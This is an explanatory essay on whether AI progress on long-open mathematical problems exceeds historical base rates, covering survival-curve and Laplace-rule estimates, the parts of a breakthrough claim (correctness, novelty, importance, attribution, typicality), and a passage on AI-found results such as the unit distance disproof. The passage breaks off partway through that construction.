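# Whether AI Progress Clusters on Long-Open Problems, and How to Judge Claims of a Breakthrough

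## What are the two questions, and what does a claim of a breakthrough assert?

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that the company's language model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The post was gone within days because the solutions were already in other people's papers, as Nusca recounts in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

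To anyone outside mathematics the two announcements looked much alike. Each came from an employee of the developer, meaning the company that builds the AI system in question, and each attached a model's name to a famous one. Between them came many more, above all the October release: OpenAI's publication on 6 October 2026 of AI-written papers on 372 open problems. (Other counts of the same release run to 377 results and 722 papers.)

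This record raises two questions. The first is whether the gains of AI systems cluster on old, famous problems, compared with how often such problems were solved before. The second is how a reader who cannot follow the mathematics can tell a real breakthrough from an overstated one.

### What makes a problem open

An open problem is a precisely stated question with no known answer. Difficulty is only one reason a problem may be open. Some problems are open because generations of specialists have failed to solve them, and others because hardly anyone has tried. A few have a published answer that nobody has connected with the question.

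The Erdős problems include all of these. Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of questions, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom began to collect them on a website in 2023 because he had trouble keeping track of which ones had solutions and which ones people had forgotten, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). By September 2026 his catalogue held 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. The totals change as Bloom adds problems and people solve them. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, gives 1,221 problems, 645 of them unresolved, as of 17 October.

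The problems vary enormously in difficulty. One that the site still listed as open in December 2025 carries a prize of $1,000. It concerns Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. The challenge is to determine whether the largest such set among the numbers from 1 to *N* has almost exactly √*N* members. Problem 397 is at the easy end. Its answer turned out to be a variant of an exercise from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

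Bloom warns on his site that a problem's open status reflects his own current belief, and that there may be literature he does not know. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran an AI system over the 700 problems that the site marked as open in December 2025 and ended with 13 answers to the questions Erdős had meant to ask. Eight of the 13 problems already had a published solution. The team concluded that the problems had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty.

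A long-open problem is an open problem that has remained unsolved for at least ten years and that specialists have tried to solve. Age alone would be too weak a test of whether a problem has resisted attempts, since every problem Erdős posed is at least thirty years old. The second condition is harder to check than the first because mathematicians rarely publish their failed attempts.

Nobody doubts that specialists tried to solve the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million each in 2000. One of them is the Riemann hypothesis. The proof came only three months after Howlett reported, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* (August 2026), that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related question.

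### Three meanings of clustering

People who say that AI progress "clusters" on open problems may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

They may mean that many solutions arrive in a short time. A plausible mechanism is that each new model brings new classes of problem within reach. For this reason Bloom, in the editors' commentary in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, expects batches of solutions followed by long periods of inactivity. (Epoch AI is a research group that measures AI progress, and FrontierMath: Open Problems is its collection of unsolved problems for testing AI systems.) His fellow editor Daniel Litt also expects a burst of mostly easier solutions and then a lull. But the timing of publication can produce a cluster by itself. If a developer saves up a year's results and releases them on one day, the papers will share a date even if the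 discoveries were spread across the year.

Or they may mean that AI systems solve a larger proportion of old, famous problems than of other problems. Suppose that in one year AI systems solved one in twenty of the long-open problems and one in twenty of the problems mathematicians had posed since 2020. That would be a burst of solutions, but not one concentrated on old problems. Newspapers would still give the opposite impression, because they would report the solution of a fifty-year-old conjecture but not of a three-year-old one. Developers add to this effect when they aim their systems at well-known problems.

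The third meaning is that progress is concentrated in certain fields or kinds of problem. In the same commentary, published with the benchmark in July 2026, Dan Romik, another of the editors, predicted that for at least a year AI breakthroughs would have fairly short proofs and would lean heavily towards counterexamples, single objects that refute a general statement. By November the Riemann proof had gone against both parts of that prediction, since it is 17 million lines long and establishes a general statement. But it is only one case, and the rest of the record may well be skewed. The usual lists of problems are skewed too. Epoch AI's collection includes only problems whose answers a computer program can check, which favours constructions, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging) and number theory. Erdős also worked largely in combinatorics and number theory. A count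 from either list will therefore show a concentration in those fields whatever AI systems are good at.

All three meanings call for a comparison with a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happened in the past. For open problems, the natural base rate is the solve rate, the chance that a problem still open at the start of a year is solved during that year. If a list of 100 famous problems had a solve rate of 2 per cent, two solutions a year would be normal. Assuming the problems are solved independently of one another, five or more would be solved by chance in about one year in twenty, so a year with five would be only weak evidence of a change. Twelve or more would have a chance of less than one in a hundred thousand, so a year with twelve would be strong evidence that something had changed. Neither count can be interpreted without knowing the solve rate. That rate also depends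 on who drew up the list and when, because a list of problems that are famous today leaves out those that were solved early and have since been forgotten.

### The five parts of a breakthrough claim

A company that announces a mathematical breakthrough by its AI system asserts, or lets the reader infer, that the result is correct, new, important, the system's own work, and typical of what the system can do.

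Correctness comes first because AI systems produce many wrong proofs. Of the 200 candidate answers that Feng and colleagues could grade, 137 had fundamental flaws. The best remedy so far is Lean, a programming language in which a mathematical proof can be written so that a computer checks every step. A proof in a journal leaves out whatever the writer expects a specialist to fill in, but in Lean every step must follow, by fixed rules of logic, from the axioms or from theorems already proved. If any step does not, Lean rejects the whole proof. Such proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A formal proof is one written in Lean or a similar language and accepted by that language's checker.

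The checker verifies a proof of the statement as somebody typed it, which may not be the statement they had in mind. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. Typing this into Lean with "natural number" in place of "positive whole number" makes it false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean allows the false statement to be entered and would reject only an attempted proof of it. The same mismatch occurs in plain English. Of the 63 answers that Feng and colleagues found technically correct, 50 solved a misreading or a faulty version of the problem, often a trivial one.

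The result also has to be new. A rediscovery is a solution presented as new that was already in the literature. Lean cannot detect one because it accepts a correct proof whether or not the result is new. For five of the eight problems that already had solutions, the DeepMind system had found the published answer. For the other three, it had produced its own argument, and people found the earlier solution afterwards. One of those earlier solutions was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, apparently made without knowing that it answered Erdős. The team at one point counted nine new autonomous solutions, but reduced the number to five after searching further and asking outside experts. This search took longer than checking the mathematics. Some of those five may also turn out not to be new. Another concern is that a model may reproduce, without attribution, an argument from its training data.

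Importance is a matter of judgement, and here it helps to have a scale that someone fixed before the solution arrived. Epoch AI sorts the problems in its collection into four tiers:

| Tier | What a solution would amount to |
|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | The problem is at least ten years old and two or more independent teams have worked on it. It connects to broader questions, but no large research programme makes it a priority. |
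| Solid Result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy to produce work of this standard as a matter of routine. Few people outside the subfield would engage with it. |
| Major Advance | The median researcher in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn at least the outline of the solution. |
| Breakthrough | The median mathematician in any area would want to hear of it. It would compete for a place among the year's best results in all of mathematics. |

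The scale mostly measures who would pay attention to a solution, so outsiders can use it by asking mathematicians from other fields whether they care. It is still rough. Epoch AI chose the lower tier whenever it was in doubt, and the editors disagree about particular problems. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, it dropped a problem in March 2026 after deciding that no solution would merit publication on its own. An AI system had already produced a solution. By that standard, the five new solutions from DeepMind would not reach the lowest tier, since the team's own experts judged that none of them amounted to a research paper. The Riemann hypothesis is in the top tier on any reading. Most results fall somewhere in between, and they are subject to Bloom's caution that the consequences of a solution can take years or decades to show.

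Whether the work is the machine's own is often the hardest part to settle, sometimes even for the people who did it. In August 2026 a team solved a well-known case of the inverse Galois problem, which asks whether a particular finite group of symmetries, known as M23, arises from a polynomial with rational coefficients. One of the team had said that it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between their reasoning and the AI's. Epoch AI credited the humans, because it used the label "solved by AI" only when the core ideas were unambiguously the machine's. A month later, after several such cases, it added a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI but that the AI did not solve alone. The two major announcements of autumn 2026 also differ in how much the AI did alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*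 (Torres, 2026) cites a comparison between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude and the October release, in which most results came from a single prompt. A modest theorem from the October release may therefore be clearer evidence of what a system does unaided, although the Riemann proof is by far the greater mathematical event.

Announcements rarely state the last part, typicality, explicitly. Readers infer that a system that solved this problem can presumably solve others like it. To justify that inference, they would need the system's success rate, which is the number of problems it solved divided by the number it attempted, on a given budget. (This differs from the solve rate, which covers everyone's work on a stock of problems in a year.) Epoch AI treats the famous results of early 2026 as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions, and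 offers its collection as the missing "denominator". Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, go further and give every system the same 68 problems and the same budget for each. Selective reporting, which means announcing successes and leaving out failures, makes the success rate impossible to know even when every announcement is true.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer announces that its system has solved a problem about colouring networks that had been open for 52 years, and publishes a Lean proof. Outside mathematicians run the checker and find that the proof passes and that the Lean statement matches the problem as worded in 1974, so the result is correct. Two specialists search the literature and find no earlier solution, so for now the result also counts as new.

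Then someone looks up the 1974 paper and finds that the question takes up one sentence in its closing remarks. Nobody appears to have worked on it since, so the 52 years it stayed open are not evidence that it was hard. No other result depends on the answer, and the problem doesn't qualify for even the lowest of Epoch AI's tiers. In an interview, one of the company's mathematicians says the system had made no progress for a week until she suggested restating the question in terms of matrices. It then finished the proof overnight, so the result counts as "human + AI". The company had tried the system on 400 problems of this sort and solved only this one, a success rate of 0.25%, but the announcement did not mention the 399 failures.

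Everything in the announcement was true. If a doctoral student now finds a 1988 conference paper that settles the question in passing, the result will no longer count as new, but it will still be correct. The parts of the claim also take very different amounts of time to check. Running a Lean proof may take a day, a proper literature search may take weeks, and judging a result's importance fairly may take much longer. Outsiders have no way to run or look up the 399 failures, so they learn the figure only if the developer discloses it.

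## How often did hard open problems fall before AI?

Nobody keeps a register of mathematical conjectures that records when each was posed and solved. Estimates of the share solved each year therefore rely on lists made for other purposes, often Wikipedia's, and they vary a good deal with the list used. For famous problems, the estimates range from about 0.5 to 2 per cent a year.

### A survival curve for conjectures

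In 2014, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and, if it had been resolved, when. The group updated the list in 2020. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) used the list to estimate how long a conjecture stays open.

The simplest method would be to average the lifetimes of the solved conjectures. That gives too short a time because it leaves out the conjectures that are still open, which include the most stubborn ones. An article in *New Scientist* in December 2010 met with this objection, according to Hisano and Sornette (2012) in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*. It used 18 solved problems to estimate a 50 per cent chance that somebody would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. (That problem asks, roughly, whether a computer can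 quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.)

Bergal used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. At each age when a conjecture was solved, it takes the conjectures that were open just before, finds the fraction solved at that age, and reduces the estimated share still open by that fraction. A conjecture that is unsolved today counts as open up to its present age and then drops out of the calculation.

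Suppose mathematicians have solved three of five conjectures, at ages 10, 40 and 80, and the other two are still open at ages 25 and 60. The solution at age 10 removes one of five, so the surviving share falls to 4/5. By age 40 the 25-year-old conjecture has dropped out and three remain. Solving one of them cuts the share by a third, from 4/5 to 8/15, or 53 per cent. At age 80 only one conjecture is left, and solving it reduces the share to zero.

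The AI Impacts curve also ends at zero, at 750 years. Bergal left that point out of the fit because the spreadsheet's fitting function could not handle a zero. The rest of the curve closely follows an exponential with a half-life of 117 years. The share of conjectures still open at age *t* is then *S*(*t*) = exp(−λ*t*), where λ is the solve rate. Setting *S*(117) to one half gives λ = ln 2 / 117 ≈ 0.0059, or about 0.6 per cent a year. At that rate, a list of 100 such conjectures would yield a solution about every 20 months. The average wait for any one of them would be 1/λ, or 169 years, which is longer than the half-life because a few conjectures stay open for centuries.

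Bergal lists several biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, and they probably remember very recent solutions too, both of which would make the rate look too high. But a conjecture may also be famous because it is hard, in which case the list leaves out easier conjectures that took a few years to solve, and the rate is too low for conjectures in general. The last hundred years of the curve are also based on few data points.

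Hisano and Sornette used the same encyclopedia eight years earlier and got a higher figure. They found reliable dates for 144 conjectures, of which 60 had been solved and 84 were still open in January 2012. Their best simple model has a solve rate of 1 per cent a year, which means an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69 years. They put little trust in this model because conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to solve seemed to be missing from the list in large numbers, and three other curves fitted the data about as well. One of these, a lognormal curve, implies a solve rate of only about 0.7 per cent a year for conjectures 167 years old.

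They also recalculated the chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024 and got 41 per cent. This matches the chance, at 1 per cent a year, of a solution within 53 years of 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the problem. But by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 years, and the same rate gives only an 11 per cent chance of a solution in the remaining twelve.

### Laplace's rule of succession

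A rule that goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives an estimate without any list. If an event occurred in *S* out of *T* trials, the rule puts the chance of it occurring in the next trial at (*S* + 1)/(*T* + 2). If each year counts as one trial, a problem that has gone unsolved for *n* years has an estimated 1/(*n* + 2) chance of being solved in the next year.

The rule initially treats every value of the yearly chance *p*, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. A year without a solution has probability 1 − *p*, so each such year makes high values of *p* less likely relative to low ones. After *n* such years, the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the weighted average of *p* is 1/(*n* + 2).

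Laplace's rule gives the Riemann hypothesis, which was 167 years old in 2026, a 1/169 chance of being solved in the next year, or 0.59 per cent. This is almost the same as the AI Impacts rate, but only because of the hypothesis's age. The rule gives 1.9 per cent for a 50-year-old conjecture and 50 per cent for a brand-new one, which is implausibly high for a serious conjecture. It also ignores what the problem is about. It is most useful for old problems, where decades of failure outweigh the arbitrary starting assumption.

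Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, point out that the answer also depends on the length of a trial. For a one-year-old problem, yearly trials give a 33 per cent chance of a solution in the coming year, and monthly trials give 48 per cent. They remove this dependence by letting the trials become infinitely short. The chance that a problem open for *T* years stays open for another *t* years is then 1/(1 + *t*/*T*), so a problem has a 50 per cent chance of staying open for at least as long again as it already has. The choice hardly matters for the Riemann hypothesis, where all three versions give a chance of between 0.59 and 0.60 per cent of a solution in the coming year.

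Whether the rule works for mathematics is something one can test, and Sempere (2023), in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, set up a test. Sempere took 206 conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems as it stood on 1 November 2022, leaving out those without a substantial article and most of the many conjectures about primes. Laplace's rule then gave each conjecture a probability based only on its age. Simulations turned these into forecasts for the whole set:

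| Years from late 2022 | Average number solved in the simulations | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.7 | 6 to 16 |
| 5 | 17.2 | 11 to 24 |
| 10 | 31.2 | 23 to 40 |

The averages come from totals that Sempere recorded in the code, *Calculating the Laplace probability for unsolved mathematical conjectures*. They amount to solving about 1.7 per cent of the conjectures a year at the start, nearly three times the AI Impacts rate, because the list includes many fairly young conjectures. The experiment could therefore distinguish between the two rates. At 0.6 per cent a year, mathematicians would solve three or four of the 206 in three years, which is below the bottom of Sempere's range. The ranges are probably somewhat too narrow, because the simulation treats the conjectures as independent and a new method sometimes solves several at once.

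The three-year check was due in late 2025, but Sempere's page still had no results in August 2026. Those results would give a recent rate for human mathematicians, because the three years ended just before most of the AI solutions. The five-year check, due in late 2027, will mix human and AI solutions.

### Lists that came before the solutions

Wikipedia's editors can add a conjecture after it has been solved. A list fixed in advance does not have this weakness, because unsolved problems remain on it.

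The seven Millennium Prize problems are one list of hard open problems. Only one was solved before 2026. Grigory Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional shapes, in papers he posted online in 2002 and 2003. That problem was open for about three years after the prize began in 2000, and the other six stayed open for all 26 years from 2000 to 2025. One solution in 3 + 6 × 26 = 159 problem-years is a rate of about 0.63 per cent per problem per year.

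A single solution is too little to estimate the rate precisely, since by standard statistical methods it is compatible with any true rate from about 0.02 to 3.5 per cent. In August 2010, *Has the Devilish Math Problem "P vs NP" Finally Been Solved?* (Moseman) reported that Vinay Deolalikar of Hewlett-Packard had circulated a proof that P does not equal NP. Other researchers soon found serious flaws in it. If the proof had been correct, the Millennium rate would have more than doubled, to 1.4 per cent.

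David Hilbert posed his 23 problems in 1900, so mathematicians have had much longer to solve them, but counting the solutions takes judgement because he worded several loosely. On a fairly generous count, ten had a complete answer by the end of 2025. Max Dehn solved the first in 1900, and Thomas Hales solved the most recent in 1998. Three were plainly open, including the Riemann hypothesis. These 13 problems were open for a combined total of about 930 years, which gives a solution rate of 1.1 per cent a year. The other ten are too vague to settle or have answers that mathematicians accept only in part. Counting them as open throughout lowers the rate to 0.5 per cent.

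Five of the ten solutions to Hilbert's problems came between 1952 and 1970, when a constant rate would have produced one or two. So solutions to famous problems sometimes clustered long before AI. The evidence for a real change in the rate is weak, though, because anyone who chooses the window after seeing the dates can usually find a cluster.

Problems that specialists set one another are solved faster. The Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory (the study of symmetry), began at a Soviet conference in 1965. In the 2026 issue, *Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook*, Khukhro and Mazurov write that more than three quarters of the problems from the first two issues now have solutions. Over roughly 60 years, this requires a rate of at least ln 4 / 60, or 2.3 per cent a year. The editors credit AI with only one of these solutions.

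There is no reliable rate for the Erdős problems. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, when AI systems contributed little. That is between five and six a month, or roughly 10 per cent a year of the 640 problems that Willems counts as unresolved in September 2025. But some of the 111 had been solved years earlier and were only marked as solved in this period. The number of open problems also grew, because Bloom was adding problems faster than people were settling them. Sawhney and Sellke (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, give 685 at the end of October 2025.

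The solve rate is much lower over a longer period. In September 2025, 35.5 per cent of the problems in the catalogue had a recorded solution. Erdős died in 1996, so every problem was then at least 29 years old. A constant solve rate could have been at most ln(1/0.645)/29, or 1.5 per cent a year, and if the typical problem was 50 years old, the rate was about 0.9 per cent. Solutions that nobody has connected with the catalogue would raise both numbers, so part of the gap between 1 and 10 per cent comes from incomplete records. Another part probably comes from increased attention, because Bloom's site led people to work on forgotten problems.

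### Why old problems should be slower to fall

An exponential curve implies that a 300-year-old conjecture is as likely to be solved next year as a new one. This is implausible if problems differ in difficulty. If 50 of 100 problems are easy, with a solve rate of 5 per cent a year, and 50 are hard, with a rate of 0.5 per cent, the average rate starts at 2.75 per cent. After 50 years, about four easy problems and 39 hard ones are left, and the average rate is 0.9 per cent. The average falls because most of the easy problems have been solved, not because any problem has become harder.

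The same argument works when difficulty varies continuously. Suppose each problem has its own constant solve rate λ, and these rates follow a gamma distribution with density proportional to λ^(*k*−1) exp(−θλ). Here *k* is the shape parameter and θ is the distribution's rate parameter, measured in years. The average solve rate at the start is *k*/θ.

A problem with solve rate λ is still open after *t* years with probability exp(−λ*t*). Multiplying the density of λ by this probability gives the distribution of solve rates among problems still open, which is proportional to λ^(*k*−1) exp(−(θ + *t*)λ). This is also a gamma distribution with shape *k*, but its second parameter is θ + *t* instead of θ. The average solve rate among problems still open is therefore *k*/(θ + *t*), which falls as *t* grows.

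With *k* = 1 and θ = 117, half of the problems are still open after 117 years, just as in the AI Impacts fit, but the solve rate starts at 0.85 per cent a year and falls to 0.35 per cent by age 167. The formula also connects the other estimates. With *k* = 1 and θ = 2, it gives 1/(*t* + 2), which is Laplace's rule with yearly trials. If *k* and θ are both very large, the problems are nearly all equally hard and the rate hardly changes with age, as in the exponential model. Laplace's rule and a constant rate therefore differ in how much they assume problems vary in difficulty. The Erdős problems vary a great deal in difficulty, and Adamczewski and Bloom add that the effort people had put into them varies just as widely.

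Lipton (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, reaches the same conflict through a different argument. If someone hears of a problem at a random moment in its lifetime, there is a 75 per cent chance that it will stay open for at least another third of its current age, which agrees with Sevilla and Erdil's formula. An 87-year-old problem therefore has a 75 per cent chance of lasting another 29 years, and a constant rate of 1 per cent a year gives almost the same probability. The two estimates diverge for older problems. The chance that a 300-year-old problem lasts another century is 75 per cent on Lipton's argument and 37 per cent at the constant rate. Lipton grants that data support the constant rate, while the argument from longevity is generic. People also seldom hear of a problem at a random moment. Lipton, for example, learned of P versus NP within months of its statement.

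The Wikipedia data may look exponential because the lists contain few easy problems. The problems then vary less in difficulty, so the solution rate falls less as the easier ones are solved. The data may also be too sparse to reveal a gradual decline in that rate. In the gamma example, 13 per cent of problems would still be open after 750 years, compared with 1 per cent on the AI Impacts curve, but hardly any conjectures are old enough to test which curve fits better.

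### More mathematicians, and more conjectures

A third reason may be that the number of mathematicians has grown, which would raise the solve rate over time and hide a decline as problems age. Hisano and Sornette had no count of mathematicians, so they used world population, which they think probably understates the profession's growth.

Accounting for growth in the number of mathematicians can change an estimate substantially. If that number has grown by 2 per cent a year since 1859, about half of all mathematical work since then was done in the last 35 years. Using Laplace's rule with each trial as one mathematician's year of work, rather than a calendar year, raises the estimated chance that the Riemann hypothesis will be resolved in 2026 from 0.6 per cent to about 2 per cent.

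That calculation makes two doubtful assumptions: that an additional mathematician today is as likely to solve the problem as one in 1859, and that the same share of the profession works on it. Davidson, forecasting AI in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, prefers to count each 1 per cent increase in the total amount of research as one trial, reasoning that progress takes ever more work. If the same method is applied to mathematics and the number of researchers grows steadily, every year contains the same number of trials, and the estimate for the Riemann hypothesis returns to about 0.6 per cent. The number of new conjectures has also grown, by about 2 per cent a year in Hisano and Sornette's data. If the profession grew at about the same pace, the number of mathematicians per new conjecture has hardly changed.

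### Which list to use

The estimates differ mainly because the lists contain different kinds of problems. Statisticians call the group used to calculate a base rate its reference class. The last column of the table assumes a constant rate.

| Reference class | Solve rate per year | Solutions in ten years per 100 open problems |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectures on Wikipedia, Bergal | 0.6% | 6 |
| Conjectures on Wikipedia, Hisano and Sornette | 1% | 10 |
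| Millennium Prize problems | 0.6% | 6 |
| Hilbert's problems | 0.5 to 1.1% | 4 to 10 |
| Kourovka Notebook, first two issues | at least 2.3% | at least 21 |
| Erdős problems, long-run average | at most about 1.5% | at most about 14 |

The Hilbert and Millennium lists are the natural comparison for a problem as old and famous as the Riemann hypothesis, and a rate between 0.5 and 1 per cent is reasonable. A technical question that matters mainly to specialists is better compared with the Kourovka problems. The long-run rate is a poor guide for an obscure Erdős problem, because it mostly reflects how seldom anyone tried to solve it. The fairer comparison is with the months after Bloom's site drew attention to such problems, when five or six a month changed status without much help from AI.

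Anyone comparing solution rates should choose the class of problems before looking at the results of 2026. Someone who learned that an AI system had solved three problems about Sidon sets, and only then looked up how often such problems had been solved in the past, would have picked that class because the increase there was large.

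## Which long-open problems has AI solved?

AI systems began to solve long-open problems in late 2025, at first modest ones and with considerable human help. By November 2026 they had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. The table lists the best-known cases by date.

| Problem | Posed | Solved | System | Kind of result | Human part | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence of Nesterov's method | 1983 | October 2025 | ChatGPT | Proof | Ernest Ryu separated correct steps from wrong ones for several days | Ryu |
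| Erdős problem 728 (divisibility) | 1996 or earlier | 4 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Proof | Prompts | Formal proof |
| Ramsey-type hypergraph problem | 2019 | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Construction | Prompts | Computer program |
| Erdős problem 1196 (primitive sets) | 1960s | Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Proof | Prompt; mathematicians wrote a paper on it | Mathematicians |
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | 20 May 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model | Counterexample | Editing of the finished proof | Mathematicians |
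| Jacobian conjecture, three dimensions | 1939 | 19 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Counterexample | Choice of problem; Levent Alpöge's own share is unclear | Lean, Isabelle, pencil and paper |
| Ten problems | 2016 or earlier | 1 August 2026 | Astra (OpenAI) | Mostly proofs | Choice of problems, help with the manuscripts | Lean |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | 6 October 2026 | OpenAI model | Proof | None reported | Lean |
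| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November 2026 | Claude | Proof | Months of expert guidance | Lean |
| Strongly polynomial linear programming; polynomial Hirsch conjecture | By 1998; 1957 in its original form | 24 November 2026 | OpenAI model | Algorithm; counterexample | None reported | Lean for the Hirsch result |

The hypergraph problem was only seven years old when a model solved it, so it does not count as long-open. Problem 728 is doubtful because it was old enough but may have had little attention from specialists.

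### From Nesterov's method to primitive sets

In 1983 Yurii Nesterov proposed a faster way for a computer to find the lowest point of a function. The method moves downhill in steps that depend on both the slope and the previous steps, so a run of large steps leads to more large steps. Nesterov could not prove that the method always settles at the bottom instead of swinging back and forth around it, and neither could anyone else for 42 years.

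Ernest Ryu, an optimisation theorist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave ChatGPT the problem in October 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the model kept giving him wrong proofs that contained correct and useful steps, which he saved and fed back in new prompts. After about 12 hours of work over three days he had a proof for a simplified version, and a few days later he had the full result. Ryu thought a top optimisation journal would publish it, but he could name only about ten people who would very much appreciate a solution.

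The next solvers were two amateurs, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college. In December 2025 they began giving Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. They noticed that the model made little headway when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems sound easier. On 4 January they had a proof for problem 728, which asks when certain numbers divide others. Barreto checked it with Aristotle, a tool from the start-up Harmonic, and nobody could find an earlier solution, Quanta Magazine reports.

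In March the same pair obtained the first solution to a problem from Epoch AI's collection. The problem concerned hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two points. It came from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to solve it. Brian had placed it in the lowest tier and expected that a solution could be published in a standard speciality journal. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that models from Google and Anthropic could also solve the problem at least some of the time when Epoch AI ran them in its own test set-up.

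Problem 1196 was harder. It concerns the possible size of primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no number divides another. Mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years, always starting from Erdős's framing in terms of probability. Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement, and the model found a proof of less than a page by a different route, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). Jared Lichtman of Stanford, a specialist on these sets, called it a "Book Proof", Erdős's highest praise, meaning a proof so elegant that God would have written it down. Price says that he cannot judge such proofs, and he relied on Barreto to find mathematicians who could. He and Barreto later wrote a paper on the result with Lichtman, Terence Tao and others.

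Google DeepMind worked on more problems, but less famous ones. In early 2025 its researchers and two outside mathematicians, Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. This system writes computer programs, keeps the ones that produce the best mathematical objects and varies them to find better ones. It slightly improved on the best known answer in 23 cases and equalled it in 36. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have got any one of these results in a few months. In May 2026 another DeepMind team announced that its agent had solved nine open Erdős problems on its own, in addition to those Feng and colleagues had reported in January.

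### The unit distance conjecture

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs. A large square grid gives nearly 2*n*, since each point away from the edge has four neighbours one unit away and each pair involves two points.

Erdős found more pairs in the grid by choosing a longer distance as the unit. On a grid of whole-number points, a point has 12 others at distance 5. Four lie along the grid lines, and eight lie three steps one way and four the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns these distances into 1 and gives nearly 6*n* pairs. At distance √325, a point has 24 neighbours, because 325 is a sum of two squares in three ways (1² + 18², 6² + 17² and 10² + 15²).

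Numbers have many such representations when they have many prime factors that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. A larger grid allows distances with more of these factors, so the number of neighbours keeps growing, but very slowly. The grid gives about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *c*, and the exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that the maximum is *n*^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. He offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982, and later $500. The best upper bound, *n*^(4/3), dates from 1984 and is well above the conjectured value. A disproof requires a fixed number ε > 0 and arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + ε) unit pairs.

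OpenAI's model found such sets. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, a companion paper by nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, gives a shorter version of its proof. The shorter proof starts from the same grid, with the point (*a*, *b*) written as the complex number *a* + *bi*. In this number system 5 is not prime, because 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which has absolute value 1, so any two points that differ by this amount are one unit apart. Every further prime that splits in this way roughly doubles the number of such unit steps. But each new prime is larger and requires a larger grid, so the exponent falls back towards 1.

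The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. Adding a root of a polynomial to the fractions gives a number field, and if the polynomial cannot be factored, its degree is the degree of the field. The grid belongs to a field of degree 2. In a suitable field of degree 2*f*, a single prime splits into *f* pairs of factors, and there is a separate choice between the two factors in each pair. The number of unit steps is then at least *u*^*f* for some constant *u*, without larger primes.

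A number in such a field corresponds to *f* complex coordinates. The construction takes the numbers in a shifted copy of a suitable lattice whose coordinates all have size at most *R*, and then keeps one coordinate of each, which puts them in the plane. In the companion paper's version,

- the number of points is at most (9*R*²/δ²)^*f*, and
- twice the number of unit pairs is at least (*uπR*²/4*v*δ²)^*f*,

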